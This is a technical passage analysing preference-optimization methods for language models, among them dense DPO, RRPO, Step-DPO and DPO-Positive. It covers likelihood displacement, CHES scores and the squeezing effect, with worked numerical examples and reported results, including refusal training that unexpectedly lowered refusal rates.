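Dense DPO replaces the log-probability of a response with a weighted average over its tokens. If $y_u$ is the unchanged part of the response and $y_c$ the corrected part, the average is

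$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{y_i\in y_u}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})+\gamma\sum_{y_i\in y_c}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\right],\qquad N=|y_u|+\gamma|y_c|.$$

In the rejected response, $y_c$ is the wrong words that the annotator replaced. Yu and colleagues set γ to 5 and β to 0.5. In the notation of the general token-weighted loss, unchanged tokens have weight $1/N$ and corrected tokens have weight $\gamma/N$. These weights sum to 1 in every response, so with γ = 1 the method is length-normalized DPO.

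### One swapped word, token by token

Suppose a photo shows three cups of tea. The model writes "The table holds two cups of tea." and the annotator changes "two" to "three". If each word and the full stop count as one token each, both sentences have seven unchanged tokens and one corrected token, so $N = 7 + 5 = 12$. The table uses made-up log-ratios from partway through training, with β = 0.5 for both methods.

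| Token | Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Added to margin, plain DPO | Added to margin, dense DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| table | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| holds | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| three / two | 0.60 | −0.50 | 0.550 | 0.229 |
| cups | −0.04 | 0.20 | −0.120 | −0.010 |
| of | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| tea | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.050 | 0.004 |
| . | 0.02 | 0.04 | −0.010 | −0.001 |
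| **Margin** | | | **0.480** | **0.223** |

The first three tokens cancel, as the shared opening did in the Australian pair. The later shared words don't cancel, because "cups" follows "three" in one sentence and "two" in the other.

The opening cancels under both methods, so upweighting the corrected word only changes its importance relative to the words after it. Those later words offset 13 percent of the corrected word's contribution in plain DPO and less than 3 percent in dense DPO. When an answer has several corrections, the unchanged text between them also counts as later text, because it follows the first difference.

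The corrected word counts for less than it does in plain DPO at the same β. Its log-ratio has a coefficient of 0.21 rather than 0.5 because of the division by $N$. Shared text cancels from the margin but still affects training because it adds to $N$. If the same swap occurred in a 64-token description, $N$ would be 68 and the coefficient would fall to 0.037.

This moves the population optimum away from the reference model. Suppose the model chooses only the number, and people prefer "three" 90 percent of the time. Plain DPO then requires a log-ratio gap of 4.4 between the two words. Dense DPO requires 10.5 in the short sentence and 60 in the long description, although the mistake is the same.

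### When the shared opening stops cancelling

The opening cancels only if $N$ is the same for both responses. Otherwise, as in length-normalized DPO, each of its tokens has a leftover coefficient of

$$\beta\left(\frac{1}{N_w}-\frac{1}{N_l}\right),$$

where $N_w$ belongs to the chosen response and $N_l$ to the rejected one. The unchanged text is the same in both responses, so $N$ differs whenever a correction has a different number of tokens from the error it replaces. With γ = 5, each extra token changes $N$ by 5.

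Deletions are the clearest case. Suppose the model wrote "The table holds three cups and a spoon." and the annotator removed "and a spoon" because there is no spoon. The chosen response has six unchanged tokens and no corrected ones, so $N_w = 6$. The rejected response has the same six plus three wrong ones, so $N_l = 6 + 15 = 21$. Each token before the deletion has a coefficient of 0.119β, half the size of the 0.238β on each wrong token. For a pure deletion, this ratio is always the number of deleted tokens divided by the number of unchanged ones, so a larger γ doesn't reduce it.

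In this case, training makes the opening more likely, which is probably harmless. If the annotator adds words, training makes the opening less likely. Even plain DPO can lower the probability of shared words after an edit when the two responses are nearly identical. Errors about objects are the most common type in the data, and the natural way to correct a mention of an object that isn't there is to delete it, so unequal values of $N$ are presumably common.

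### One answer, different scores against different opponents

"Corrected" describes a word's relation to another response, so a response that appears in two pairs can have different weights in each. Take three short captions:

- A: "The table holds three cups."
- B: "The table holds two cups."
- C: "The table holds two bowls."

Compared with A, the word in B that differs is "two". Compared with C, it is "cups". In both pairs $N$ is 10. Suppose the log-ratio of "two" is −0.6, the log-ratio of "cups" after "two" is 0.5, and those of B's other tokens are zero. With β = 0.5, B's implicit reward is

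$$0.5\times\frac{5(-0.6)+0.5}{10}=-0.125\ \text{ against A},\qquad 0.5\times\frac{-0.6+5(0.5)}{10}=0.095\ \text{ against C}.$$

B's score is negative in one comparison and positive in the other. In plain DPO, it would be −0.05 in both.

As with AttentionPO and SamPO, there may then be no policy that fits all the comparisons. Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 0.8, 0.4 and 0, so people prefer A to B 60 percent of the time, B to C 60 percent of the time, and A to C 69 percent of the time. Suppose also that these are the only captions the model can write, and that the reference model gives each a probability of one third. Let $a$ and $b$ be the log-ratios of "three" and "two", and let $k$ and $l$ be those of "cups" and "bowls" after "two". ("Cups" is certain after "three", so its log-ratio there is zero.) A and C differ in two words, so $N$ is 14 for that pair. Fitting all three comparisons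 requires

$$\frac{\beta\,[5(a-b)-k]}{10}=0.4,\qquad \frac{\beta\cdot 5(k-l)}{10}=0.4,\qquad \frac{\beta\cdot 5(a-b-l)}{14}=0.8.$$

Solving these with β = 0.5 gives $k = -1.6$ and $l = -3.2$. Both continuations of "two" would have to become less likely than in the reference model, which is impossible because their probabilities must sum to one. Removing the division by $N$ alone wouldn't fix this, because the first two margins would then add up to $(\gamma-1)\beta k$ more than the third. Their sum would match the third margin only if γ were 1 or training left the probability of "cups" unchanged.

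No single reward function can produce these margins. If a policy fits the first two comparisons exactly, its margins are 0.4 for A over B and 0.4 for B over C, but only 0.50 for A over C. With fixed rewards, the margin for A over C would have to be 0.8, the sum of the other two.

The policy with the lowest loss therefore depends on which pairs are in the data, even with unlimited comparisons of each and a fully flexible policy:

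| Pairs in the data | A: three cups | B: two cups | C: two bowls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense DPO, A–B and B–C | 73% | 22% | 4% |
| Dense DPO, A–B and A–C | 74% | 25% | 1% |
| Dense DPO, B–C and A–C | 94% | 5% | 1% |
| Dense DPO, all three equally often | 81% | 17% | 2% |
| Plain DPO with β = 0.25, any of these | 80% | 16% | 3% |

The last row uses a β of 0.25 because dense DPO puts that coefficient on the corrected word when $N$ is 10. People's preferences are the same in every row, but the probability of the best caption under dense DPO varies from 73 to 94 percent, depending on which captions annotators compared.

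### How far the claimed equivalence holds

Ordinary DPO is equivalent to KL-regularized RLHF because an exact identity relates a response's reward to its log-ratio. Yu and colleagues start from this identity but replace the log-probability with their weighted average. That average isn't the response's log-probability under any policy the model samples from, so the identity no longer applies. The three captions show that choosing a suitable reward can't fix this, since the margins may not match any reward.

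The equivalence does hold when the weights only rescale β. If the compared responses have the same length and differ only in their last word, everything before that word cancels and each swapped word has a coefficient of $\beta\gamma/N$. Dense DPO is then plain DPO with β multiplied by $\gamma/N$. The same is true if the words after the swap are certain to follow it. If the responses have no unchanged words and all have length $n$, γ cancels and the method is plain DPO with β divided by $n$.

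If all responses have the same length, every pair differs at the same positions, and later words are uncertain, the weights depend only on position. The exact result for prefix-dependent weights then applies, so there is a single optimum, which generally differs from that of the usual objective.

The conflict between pairs probably had little direct effect in RLHF-V, because the data contain one correction per answer rather than comparisons among three or more answers. Some policy always fits a single pair. But the corrected version is always the preferred one, so the trained policy depends on when training stops and how the network generalizes. Yu and colleagues trained for seven passes over the data. Their results can show whether the weights were useful in that setting, but they can't confirm that dense DPO has the same optimum as RLHF.

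### A difference of three answers

The main evidence for the weights is a comparison with plain DPO. Annotators checked each model's answers to 146 prompts, 50 of them requests for detailed descriptions and 96 mostly short questions. The table gives the percentage of answers with at least one hallucination.

| Model | Any type | Objects | Positions | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin, before any of this training | 74.7% | 33.6% | 16.4% | 26.0% |
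| After fine-tuning on image questions | 65.1% | 34.3% | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| Then plain DPO on the corrections | 57.5% | 21.9% | 11.6% | 11.6% |
| Then dense DPO on the corrections | 55.5% | 21.9% | 7.5% | 14.4% |

The overall difference is only three answers, 81 compared with 84, though Yu and colleagues conclude that the comparison shows the advantage of dense DPO. Even if the two models differed on only those three answers, all three would favour the same model by chance a quarter of the time. Dense DPO had six fewer answers with position errors and four more with number errors. The two methods tied on object errors, the most common type in the training data.

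On the 96 short questions alone, the rates were 52.1 and 54.2 percent, a difference of two answers. Those questions are part of the 146, so this result isn't independent support.

The corrections seem to have mattered much more than the weights. The final model gave 28 fewer answers with hallucinations than Muffin. Fine-tuning on ordinary image questions accounted for 14 of these and plain DPO on the corrections for 11, which leaves 3 for the weights. Yu and colleagues also trained a model on 2,200 ranked pairs from another project instead of their own data, and their method reached a comparable hallucination rate with only 200 corrections.

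The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of γ either, because dense DPO also divides by $N$ and plain DPO doesn't. If the corrected segments average two words, a typical answer has an $N$ of about 86. With β = 0.5, the coefficient is then 0.029 for a corrected word and 0.006 for an unchanged one, while plain DPO at the same β would use 0.5 for both. A run with γ = 1 and the same normalization would have separated the two effects.

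### Drift and RRPO

A later comparison also found little difference between dense and plain DPO. Sarkar and Etemad (2025), in *Self-alignment of Large Video Language Models with Refined Regularized Preference Optimization*, trained LongVU, a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about videos. To make rejected answers, they hid parts of each video, shuffled its frames, and collected the mistakes the model then made. For long answers, GPT-4o-mini inserted those mistakes into the correct text, so the two versions had nearly the same wording, as they do when a person corrects a model's answer.

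Their method, Refined Regularized Preference Optimization (RRPO), goes further than dense DPO. Phrases that differ have a weight of 1 and all other tokens a weight of 0. To prevent the model from learning to write the right phrases in broken sentences, RRPO adds a separate penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RRPO}}=-\log\sigma(u)+\alpha\sum_t\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y^+_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y^+_{<t})\big),$$

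where $u$ is the margin from the differing phrases and $y^+$ is the chosen response. The penalty compares the two models' full next-token distributions at every position in the chosen response, including positions where the preference part has no weight.

| Method | TVBench | VideoHallucer | VideoMME | MLVU | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongVU before training | 53.7 | 39.2 | 56.2 | 63.6 | |
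| Plain DPO | 54.3 | 40.9 | 56.6 | 63.6 | 0.7 |
| Dense DPO | 54.2 | 41.7 | 56.7 | 63.6 | 0.9 |
| RRPO without the KL penalty | 54.9 | 39.1 | 57.4 | 63.9 | 0.6 |
| RRPO with ordinary DPO rewards | 54.3 | 43.0 | 57.8 | 64.5 | 1.7 |
| RRPO | 56.5 | 44.0 | 57.7 | 64.5 | 2.5 |

Nearly all of dense DPO's small advantage over plain DPO came from the hallucination benchmark, VideoHallucer. In RRPO, restricting the margin to the differing phrases improved on plain DPO only when the KL penalty was also present. The penalty alone produced most of the gain, and the phrase weights added to it.

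Sarkar and Etemad also report that dense DPO, like plain DPO, drifted far from its starting model, and they attribute this to weak regularization. They give a KL divergence of 20 for plain DPO and 1 for RRPO, even though RRPO used a learning rate ten times higher.

The division by $N$ may explain dense DPO's drift. In the typical answer above, the corrected words alone would need a total log-ratio gap of about 75, or 14 per corrected word, to predict a 90 percent preference. At that distance, β barely restrains the policy, even though 0.5 is high compared with the values common in DPO. But the drift also depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

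Sarkar and Etemad explain RRPO's stability differently. They bound the size of the gradient by the number of tokens in the margin, which is smaller for RRPO than for plain DPO. When the two responses are nearly identical, this comparison exaggerates the difference between the methods, because plain DPO's bound includes the shared opening, whose gradients cancel exactly. A smaller upper bound also doesn't prove that the gradient itself is smaller. The explicit KL penalty seems a more convincing explanation, especially since two other methods with similar penalties also stayed close to their starting models.

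RRPO's phrase weights still depend on the pair, so they have the same conflict as dense DPO's. For captions A, B and C, the first two margins would add up to $\beta k$ more than the third. The KL penalty also covers only the chosen response. If the chosen phrase is "three cups" and the rejected one is "two bowls", the probability of "bowls" after "two" can fall to zero without penalty, which makes the margin grow without limit. A fully flexible policy could therefore minimize the loss without making "three" more likely. A real network shares parameters between contexts and is unlikely to do exactly this, but the phrase weights and the penalty don't guarantee that the correct phrase becomes more likely.

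### Putting the shared opening in the prompt

Step-DPO, a 2024 method by Lai and colleagues, handles the shared opening without token weights. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) describes the method as using a mathematical problem and the correct solution steps before the first error as the prompt. Training then compares only a correct next step with the incorrect one. In the tea example, the prompt would be the photo plus "The table holds", and the responses would be "three" and "two".

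For plain DPO, moving the shared opening into the prompt doesn't change the loss, because the opening cancels anyway. It would change a loss that divides by length, where an opening left in the responses doesn't fully cancel and reduces the weight on the correction. Step-DPO differs from DPO on full solutions because it discards everything after the compared step, including the later text that dense DPO only downweights.

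All the remaining tokens have a weight of 1, so a response has the same score against every opponent. The optimum then depends on how people judge a partial answer. *GPO* (2025) analyses the case where the preferred step is the one with the higher advantage, meaning the better expected result if the reference model finished the answer. Its theorem implies that the optimum is

$$\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A^{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(x,y_{<i};\,y_i)}{\beta}\right),$$

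where each $y_i$ is a step and $A^{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$ is its advantage.

This generally differs from the KL-regularized optimum for whole responses, which values each step on the assumption that the trained policy will finish the answer. In the earlier two-token example, one of B's two continuations was so bad that B's expected reward under the reference model was −0.95, compared with 1 for A. If steps are valued by that expected reward, B has a probability of 12 percent at the optimum. Under ordinary DPO it has 36 percent, because ordinary DPO accounts for the policy learning to avoid the bad continuation. Comparing single steps removes the conflict between pairs, but it can still change which behaviour is optimal.

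### What the RLHF-V group used next

The project's code page, *Towards Trustworthy MLLMs via Behavior Alignment from Fine-grained Correctional Human Feedback* (2023), lists a larger set of about 5,700 corrections to answers from several other models, released in January 2024. In April 2024 the group used its data to train MiniCPM-V 2.0, a small image model meant to run on personal devices.

*RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, May 2024), a later method from the same group, doesn't use segment weights. It samples several answers to the same prompt from one model. A language model splits each answer into separate claims, and an open image model judges whether each claim is true. The answer with fewer rejected claims becomes the chosen response, and training uses ordinary DPO with a β of 0.1. Two independently sampled answers can differ almost everywhere, so there are no corrected segments to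 upweight.

LLaVA 1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, mentioned nonexistent objects in 28.5 percent of its image descriptions after training on the older RLHF-V corrections, but in only 10.1 percent after training on new pairs built from the same prompts. When the researchers kept the new method but replaced the chosen answers with the human-corrected ones, the rate was 25.7 percent, even though the human text was more accurate. They suspect that human corrections introduce superficial patterns that the model learns instead of accuracy.

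*RLAIF-V* (2025) also suggests a possible mismatch between models. Its supplementary material reports that none of the answers in the correction data came from LLaVA 1.5, and 39 percent came from Muffin, whose pattern of errors across question types correlated negatively with LLaVA 1.5's. These experiments compare data sources, so they don't show that segment weights are harmful.

The group also moved length correction out of the training loss. It filtered the pairs so that chosen and rejected answers differed by less than one word in average length. At inference, it used the trained model's implicit reward to pick the best of several sampled answers, and only then divided that reward by length. The selected answers averaged 7.7 words shorter than ordinary samples without the division and 3.9 words longer with it. Dividing at selection time changes which answer a user sees but not DPO's training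 optimum.

The group's later models continued with this approach. *MiniCPM-V* (2024) reports DPO on 6,000 RLAIF-V pairs from 3,000 images. *MiniCPM-V 4.5* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) still used DPO on RLAIF-V pairs, now from videos as well as images.

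## Training on near-identical responses: why preferred answers can lose probability

Even ordinary DPO, which gives every token a weight of 1, can widen the margin between two responses while both lose probability. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as occurring when the loss falls over a training run but the average log-probability of the chosen responses ends lower than it started.

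The lost probability has to go to other responses. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if those responses are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. For example, moving probability from "The capital of Australia is Canberra." to "Canberra is the capital of Australia." would be benign, but moving it to "Melbourne" would be catastrophic.

Several methods change token weights to prevent displacement. A fall in the chosen response's probability usually doesn't imply that the optimum has moved, though it can look that way.

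### One prompt and one-word answers

Earlier papers attributed displacement to limited model capacity, interference between training examples, long responses, or the fine-tuning that usually precedes DPO. Razin and colleagues tested a case where few of these could apply, training on a single prompt with one-token answers in each run. In the prompt, they gave the model a statement about whether ends justify means and asked if it would say such a thing. After briefly fine-tuning the model on one-word answers, they ran 100 steps of DPO with a β of 0.1. They repeated this for up to ten prompts per pair of answers. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability between any two steps of a run, averaged over runs.

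| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Fall in chosen token's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes", other spellings of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.77 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", other spellings of "no" |
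| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other spellings of "sure" |

"Other spellings" include lowercase versions and versions with a space in front, which the model treats as separate tokens. The largest fall in the table, from 0.99 to 0.03, is harmless because the model still answers yes in another spelling. The worrying rows are those where the two answers mean nearly the same thing and the opposite answer gains probability. The preferred answer's probability also fell, by between 0.10 and 0.99, in models that skipped the initial fine-tuning, so that step can't be the only cause.

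The result looks less alarming in light of the appendix, which lists the tokens whose probability had risen most after 5, 25 and 100 steps. In four of the six rows, the chosen token was still well above its starting probability after 100 steps, by 0.18 for OLMo's "Yes" and by 0.71 to 0.86 for Llama's "Sure" and both Gemma rows. It rose sharply in the first few steps and then lost part of the gain. The paper defines displacement by comparing the start of training with the end, so those runs don't show it.

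The shift to the opposite answer was also temporary in the most striking case. When OLMo was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 after five steps. After 25 steps, two other spellings of "no" had gained 0.99 between them, leaving almost no probability for "Yes". Stopping after five steps would therefore have produced a model that often gave the wrong answer, a problem that a longer run would have avoided.

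### How pushing down "Never" lowers "No"

A language model summarizes the text so far in a hidden vector $h$ before it writes each token. Each token $z$ in the vocabulary has an unembedding vector $W_z$, and the token's score, or logit, is the inner product $\langle W_z, h\rangle$. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Every token's logit depends on the same $h$, so a training step that changes $h$ to adjust two tokens' logits also changes the logits of all the others.

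To widen the gap between "No" and "Never", gradient descent moves $h$ in the direction $W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}}$. The logit of any token $z$ then changes in proportion to

$$\langle W_z,\; W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}}\rangle.$$

For "No" itself, this is $\|W_{\text{No}}\|^2 - \langle W_{\text{No}}, W_{\text{Never}}\rangle$, which is negative if the two vectors overlap enough. In a made-up example where the first coordinate measures agreement and the second emphasis, "Never" is a stronger and more emphatic "No".

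| Token | Vector | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−1, 0) | −1 | 90% | 60% |
| Never | (−2, 1) | −3 | 2% | 0.2% |
| Yes | (1, 0) | +1 | 8% | 40% |

The direction from "Never" to "No" is (1, −1), which points toward agreement. Both "No" and "Never" lose probability to "Yes", a token that neither response contains, but "Never" loses proportionally more. Their log-probability gap therefore grows by 2, and the training loss falls.

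The same step also changes the unembeddings. It adds a multiple of $h$ to the vector for "No" and subtracts it from the vector for "Never", which raises the logit of "No" in proportion to $\|h\|^2$. Whether "No" loses probability overall depends on which effect is larger and on how much probability the other tokens have. Razin and colleagues prove a formula that combines these effects. They also prove that if $h$ is frozen and only the unembeddings are trained, the chosen token never loses probability, because the logit of "No" rises, the logit of "Never" falls, and the others stay the same.

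For longer responses, a similar calculation works with gradients. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. One small DPO step on the pair changes the log-probability of the chosen response in proportion to

$$\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle.$$

The first term comes from pushing the chosen response up, and the second from pushing the rejected one down. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured the overlap $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ for a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on test pairs from UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset, and found it was positive for 71.4 percent of the pairs. For those pairs, pushing down the rejected response also pushes down the chosen one, although the chosen one falls overall only if the overlap exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. They also found displacement on held-out data, where the average log-probability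 of both chosen and rejected responses fell after DPO.

Training on one preference pair can also change the probabilities of responses outside that pair. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a single training step on one pair raised the probability of the chosen response and lowered that of the rejected one, but it also raised the probability of responses with similar meanings. The paper suggests that on larger datasets this spillover can cause displacement, in which preferred responses lose probability. Razin and colleagues show how, for one-token answers, training on a second prompt can lower the probability of the first prompt's chosen answer even if the two prompts' answers don't contradict each other.

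### A score for similarity inside the model

To predict which pairs cause displacement, Razin and colleagues simplify their formula into the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score. Add up the hidden vectors from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response and call the sum $S_w$. Let $S_l$ be the same sum for the rejected response. Then

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle S_w, S_l\rangle - \|S_w\|^2.$$

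The score has the same form as the gradient expression with the sign reversed, so a high score predicts a fall in the preferred answer's probability. The exact formula multiplies each pair of hidden vectors by a coefficient that can be positive or negative. The score sets all these coefficients to 1, although about 30 percent of them are negative in practice.

They tested the score by ranking the pairs in a dataset and training separately on five subsets of 512 pairs, taken from the bottom of the ranking to the top. On UltraFeedback, the subsets' order by score exactly matched their order by displacement. Training on low-scoring pairs made the chosen responses more likely, while training on high-scoring pairs made them much less likely. Edit distance, the number of token changes needed to turn one response into the other, barely predicted displacement. In ordinary preference data, then, how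 similar two responses look is a poor guide to whether training on them causes displacement.

The score may succeed partly because it reflects length. For Llama-3-8B, more than 99 percent of the inner products between hidden vectors were positive, so a longer rejected response adds positive terms and raises the score. Pairs with high scores tended to have longer rejected responses. DPO can also widen the margin on such pairs by making all text less likely, as the experiments on length bias showed. Razin and colleagues compared their score with edit distance and the similarity of the final hidden vectors, but not with the difference in length, which would have been a more demanding comparison.

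Close pairs aren't always bad training data. *DCRM* (2025) proposes a measure of pair quality that is higher when the reward gap is large and the two responses are close in wording and in probability. The reasoning is the same as for RLHF-V's corrections. Rating close pairs highly is compatible with the CHES result if a pair can be close in wording but far apart in the model's internal representations, as "three cups" and "two cups" might be.

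### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues tried to train two models to refuse unsafe requests. They took about 370 training prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests, and had each model generate two responses to each prompt. If one response refused and the other complied, they marked the refusal as preferred. If both refused or both complied, they used a reward model to choose the preferred response. More than 70 percent of the prompts produced two refusals, because the models already refused most of the time.

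After one pass of DPO, Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The training had no competing goal such as helpfulness, so a trade-off can't explain the drop.

Pairs in which both responses refused or both complied tended to have high length-corrected CHES scores. Training only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of compliant responses, lowered the refusal rate about as much as training on all the pairs. Training on only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest scores raised it. Adding a loss term that directly rewards the probability of the chosen response also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less. Switching to human-labelled pairs from other models, each with one refusal and one compliant response, prevented the drop too, though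 that run used a lower learning rate.

The filtered run kept 5 percent of the 370 pairs, or about 18, which is less than one training batch of 32. The full dataset fills about twelve batches, so the two runs differed in the amount of training as well as in the choice of pairs. Filters that kept more than 15 percent of the pairs did not prevent the drop. Less training could explain why the refusal rate didn't fall, but not why it rose, so the choice of pairs probably mattered. A run on a random 5 percent of the pairs would have separated the two effects.

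Razin and colleagues don't claim that DPO usually does this, and they note that DPO has improved many models. They tested small models from 2024 and chose the highest learning rate at which the loss still went down, which was 50 times the rate in their other experiments.

### Identical words after a correction

The pairs in RLHF-V differ only at a few corrected words. *Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024) analyses the extreme case, where the two responses differ in one token, and focuses on the identical words after that token. According to *MaPPO* (2025), *Smaug* found that the expected DPO gradient often lowers the likelihood of the preferred response.

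The tea captions show how this can happen. One has "three cups of tea" and the other has "two cups of tea". Let $p$ be the model's distribution over the next word after "three", and $q$ its distribution after "two". The word "cups" contributes $\log p(\text{cups}) - \log q(\text{cups})$ to the margin. The gradient of $\log p(\text{cups})$ with respect to the logits is $e - p$, where $e$ is a vector with 1 for "cups" and 0 for every other word. The gradient of $\log q(\text{cups})$ is $e - q$. If the model had separate logits for the two contexts, training would raise the probability of "cups" after "three" and lower it after "two".

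But the two contexts are nearly the same, and a network that treats them alike will move both sets of logits together. The combined push is then

$$(e - p) - (e - q) = q - p.$$

If "cups" is more likely after the correct number than after the wrong one, this push lowers the probability of "cups" in both captions.

The drop in log-probability at each later word may be small, but the drops add up. Suppose "cups" has a probability of 0.9 after "three" and 0.8 after "two", with only one other word possible in each case. A small step of size $\eta$ then lowers the log-probability of "cups" after "three" by $0.02\eta$. If the model gives "three" a probability of 0.95 and "two" 0.04, the same step raises the log-probability of "three" by only $0.09\eta$. Five later words like "cups" would outweigh that gain and make the chosen caption less likely. A long image description or worked solution can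 have dozens of identical words after a correction. The words before the correction have no such effect, because their gradients cancel.

This explanation holds only if the model is already fairly sure of the correct token and processes the two contexts almost identically. Razin and colleagues accept that small edit distances caused displacement in the controlled settings of Pal and colleagues, but their own results suggest that edit distance isn't the main cause in general preference data. Mathematics may be closer to those controlled settings. Several papers found that DPO lowered scores on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks, where few responses are correct and almost any displacement does harm.

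The remedy of Pal and colleagues, DPO-Positive, gives the chosen response's log-ratio extra weight whenever its probability is below its starting value. With $\rho$ as the probability ratio between the policy and the reference model, the margin becomes

$$\beta\Big[\log\rho(y_w) - \log\rho(y_l) - \lambda\max\big(0,\,-\log\rho(y_w)\big)\Big].$$

When the chosen response is at least as likely as it was under the reference model, the loss is ordinary DPO. Below that level, the coefficient of $\log\rho(y_w)$ rises from 1 to $1+\lambda$, so lowering the probability of both responses widens the margin less, or even shrinks it.

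DPO-Positive changes the population optimum, even though the problem it addresses can occur without any change in the optimum. Its extra term depends on which response won, so the same response can score differently when it wins and when it loses. In the earlier choice between Canberra and Sydney, setting λ to 1 moves the optimum from 90 to 81 percent Canberra. The 10 percent of comparisons that Sydney wins now carry a penalty because Sydney is below its starting probability. The policy can reduce that penalty by writing "Sydney" more often. If Canberra won every comparison, the penalty would never apply to Sydney.

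A more common remedy, also used in the refusal experiment, is to add a term that directly rewards the probability of the chosen response. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that such a term largely suppressed the decline in the chosen responses' probability under length-normalized DPO. The paper leaves open whether displacement would have occurred without the term.

### The squeezing effect

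Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, explain the fall through what a softmax does when training pushes down an unlikely token. A gradient step that lowers the log-probability of a token subtracts from that token's logit and adds to every other logit in proportion to that token's current probability. The most likely token therefore gains most. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 80, 15, 4 and 1 percent, and training pushes down the last one with a step of size 1:

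| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 80% | 89.0% |
| Second | 15% | 8.7% |
| Third | 4% | 2.1% |
| Rejected | 1% | 0.2% |

The most likely token gains 9 points, less than 1 of which comes from the rejected token. The rest comes from the two tokens in the middle, which do not appear in the loss. If the chosen response is one of those, it becomes less likely. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is strongest when the rejected response was already improbable, as it often is when people or other models wrote the responses.

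Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 preference pairs. During DPO, every type of response they tracked became less likely, including rephrasings of the chosen response. To find where the probability had gone, they summed the log-probabilities of the model's most likely token at each position of the chosen response. This total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Probability was moving to the tokens that were already most likely, which needn't form a good answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is why models sometimes repeat phrases after DPO.

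The proposed remedy is to fine-tune on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer improbable. The resulting model was at first slightly worse than one fine-tuned on chosen responses alone, winning 47 percent of comparisons judged by ChatGPT. After four passes of DPO, it won 69 percent according to ChatGPT and 60 percent according to Claude.

Razin and colleagues object that squeezing can't be the full explanation. Ren and Sutherland analyse a model with a fixed hidden vector, where displacement is impossible for a single pair of one-token answers. The push on the rejected token adds to the other logits in proportion to their probabilities, but the push on the chosen token subtracts the same amounts, so only the two tokens' own logits change.

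That objection holds for a single position but is weaker for whole responses. The two pushes cancel only where both responses have the same preceding text. After the first difference, each later word of the rejected response is pushed down in a context that doesn't occur in the chosen response, so nothing offsets the squeezing there. The squeezing can then affect the chosen response through shared parameters. Both explanations probably contribute in long responses.

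Later measurements confirm that preferred answers can lose probability, but they don't settle why. *Gradient-Gated DPO* found that both labelled responses became less likely in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, while probability concentrated on outputs the model was already confident in. *ACPO* (2026) tracked implicit rewards in models that handle images and text. Under ordinary DPO, the chosen response's reward rose at first, then fell markedly after step 1,000. ACPO's loss, which limits how the chosen and rejected rewards can move, kept the chosen reward high and reached a slightly larger margin between the two. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes the problem to pairs whose rejected response is easy to recognize as bad. The loss on those pairs is already small, but training can still push disproportionately hard against the rejected response.

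### What a fall in probability shows about the optimum

A policy can minimize DPO's loss on a dataset and still make the chosen response much less likely. In the earlier three-city example, Policy C cut Canberra's probability from 40 to 9 percent and made Melbourne more likely, though Melbourne appeared in no comparison. This kind of displacement happens because the data don't constrain how much probability goes to responses outside the comparisons.

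A chosen response can also correctly lose probability at the population optimum, where every response with a reward below $\beta\log Z(x)$ is less likely than under the reference model. It can be below that level if it was only the better of two poor answers. If people really preferred Melbourne by 3 points, policy C would be correct.

Rafailov and colleagues point out a case where the average has to fall. Before DPO, practitioners often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses. If it then matched their distribution exactly, the average log-ratio over chosen responses would be

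$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi\big),$$

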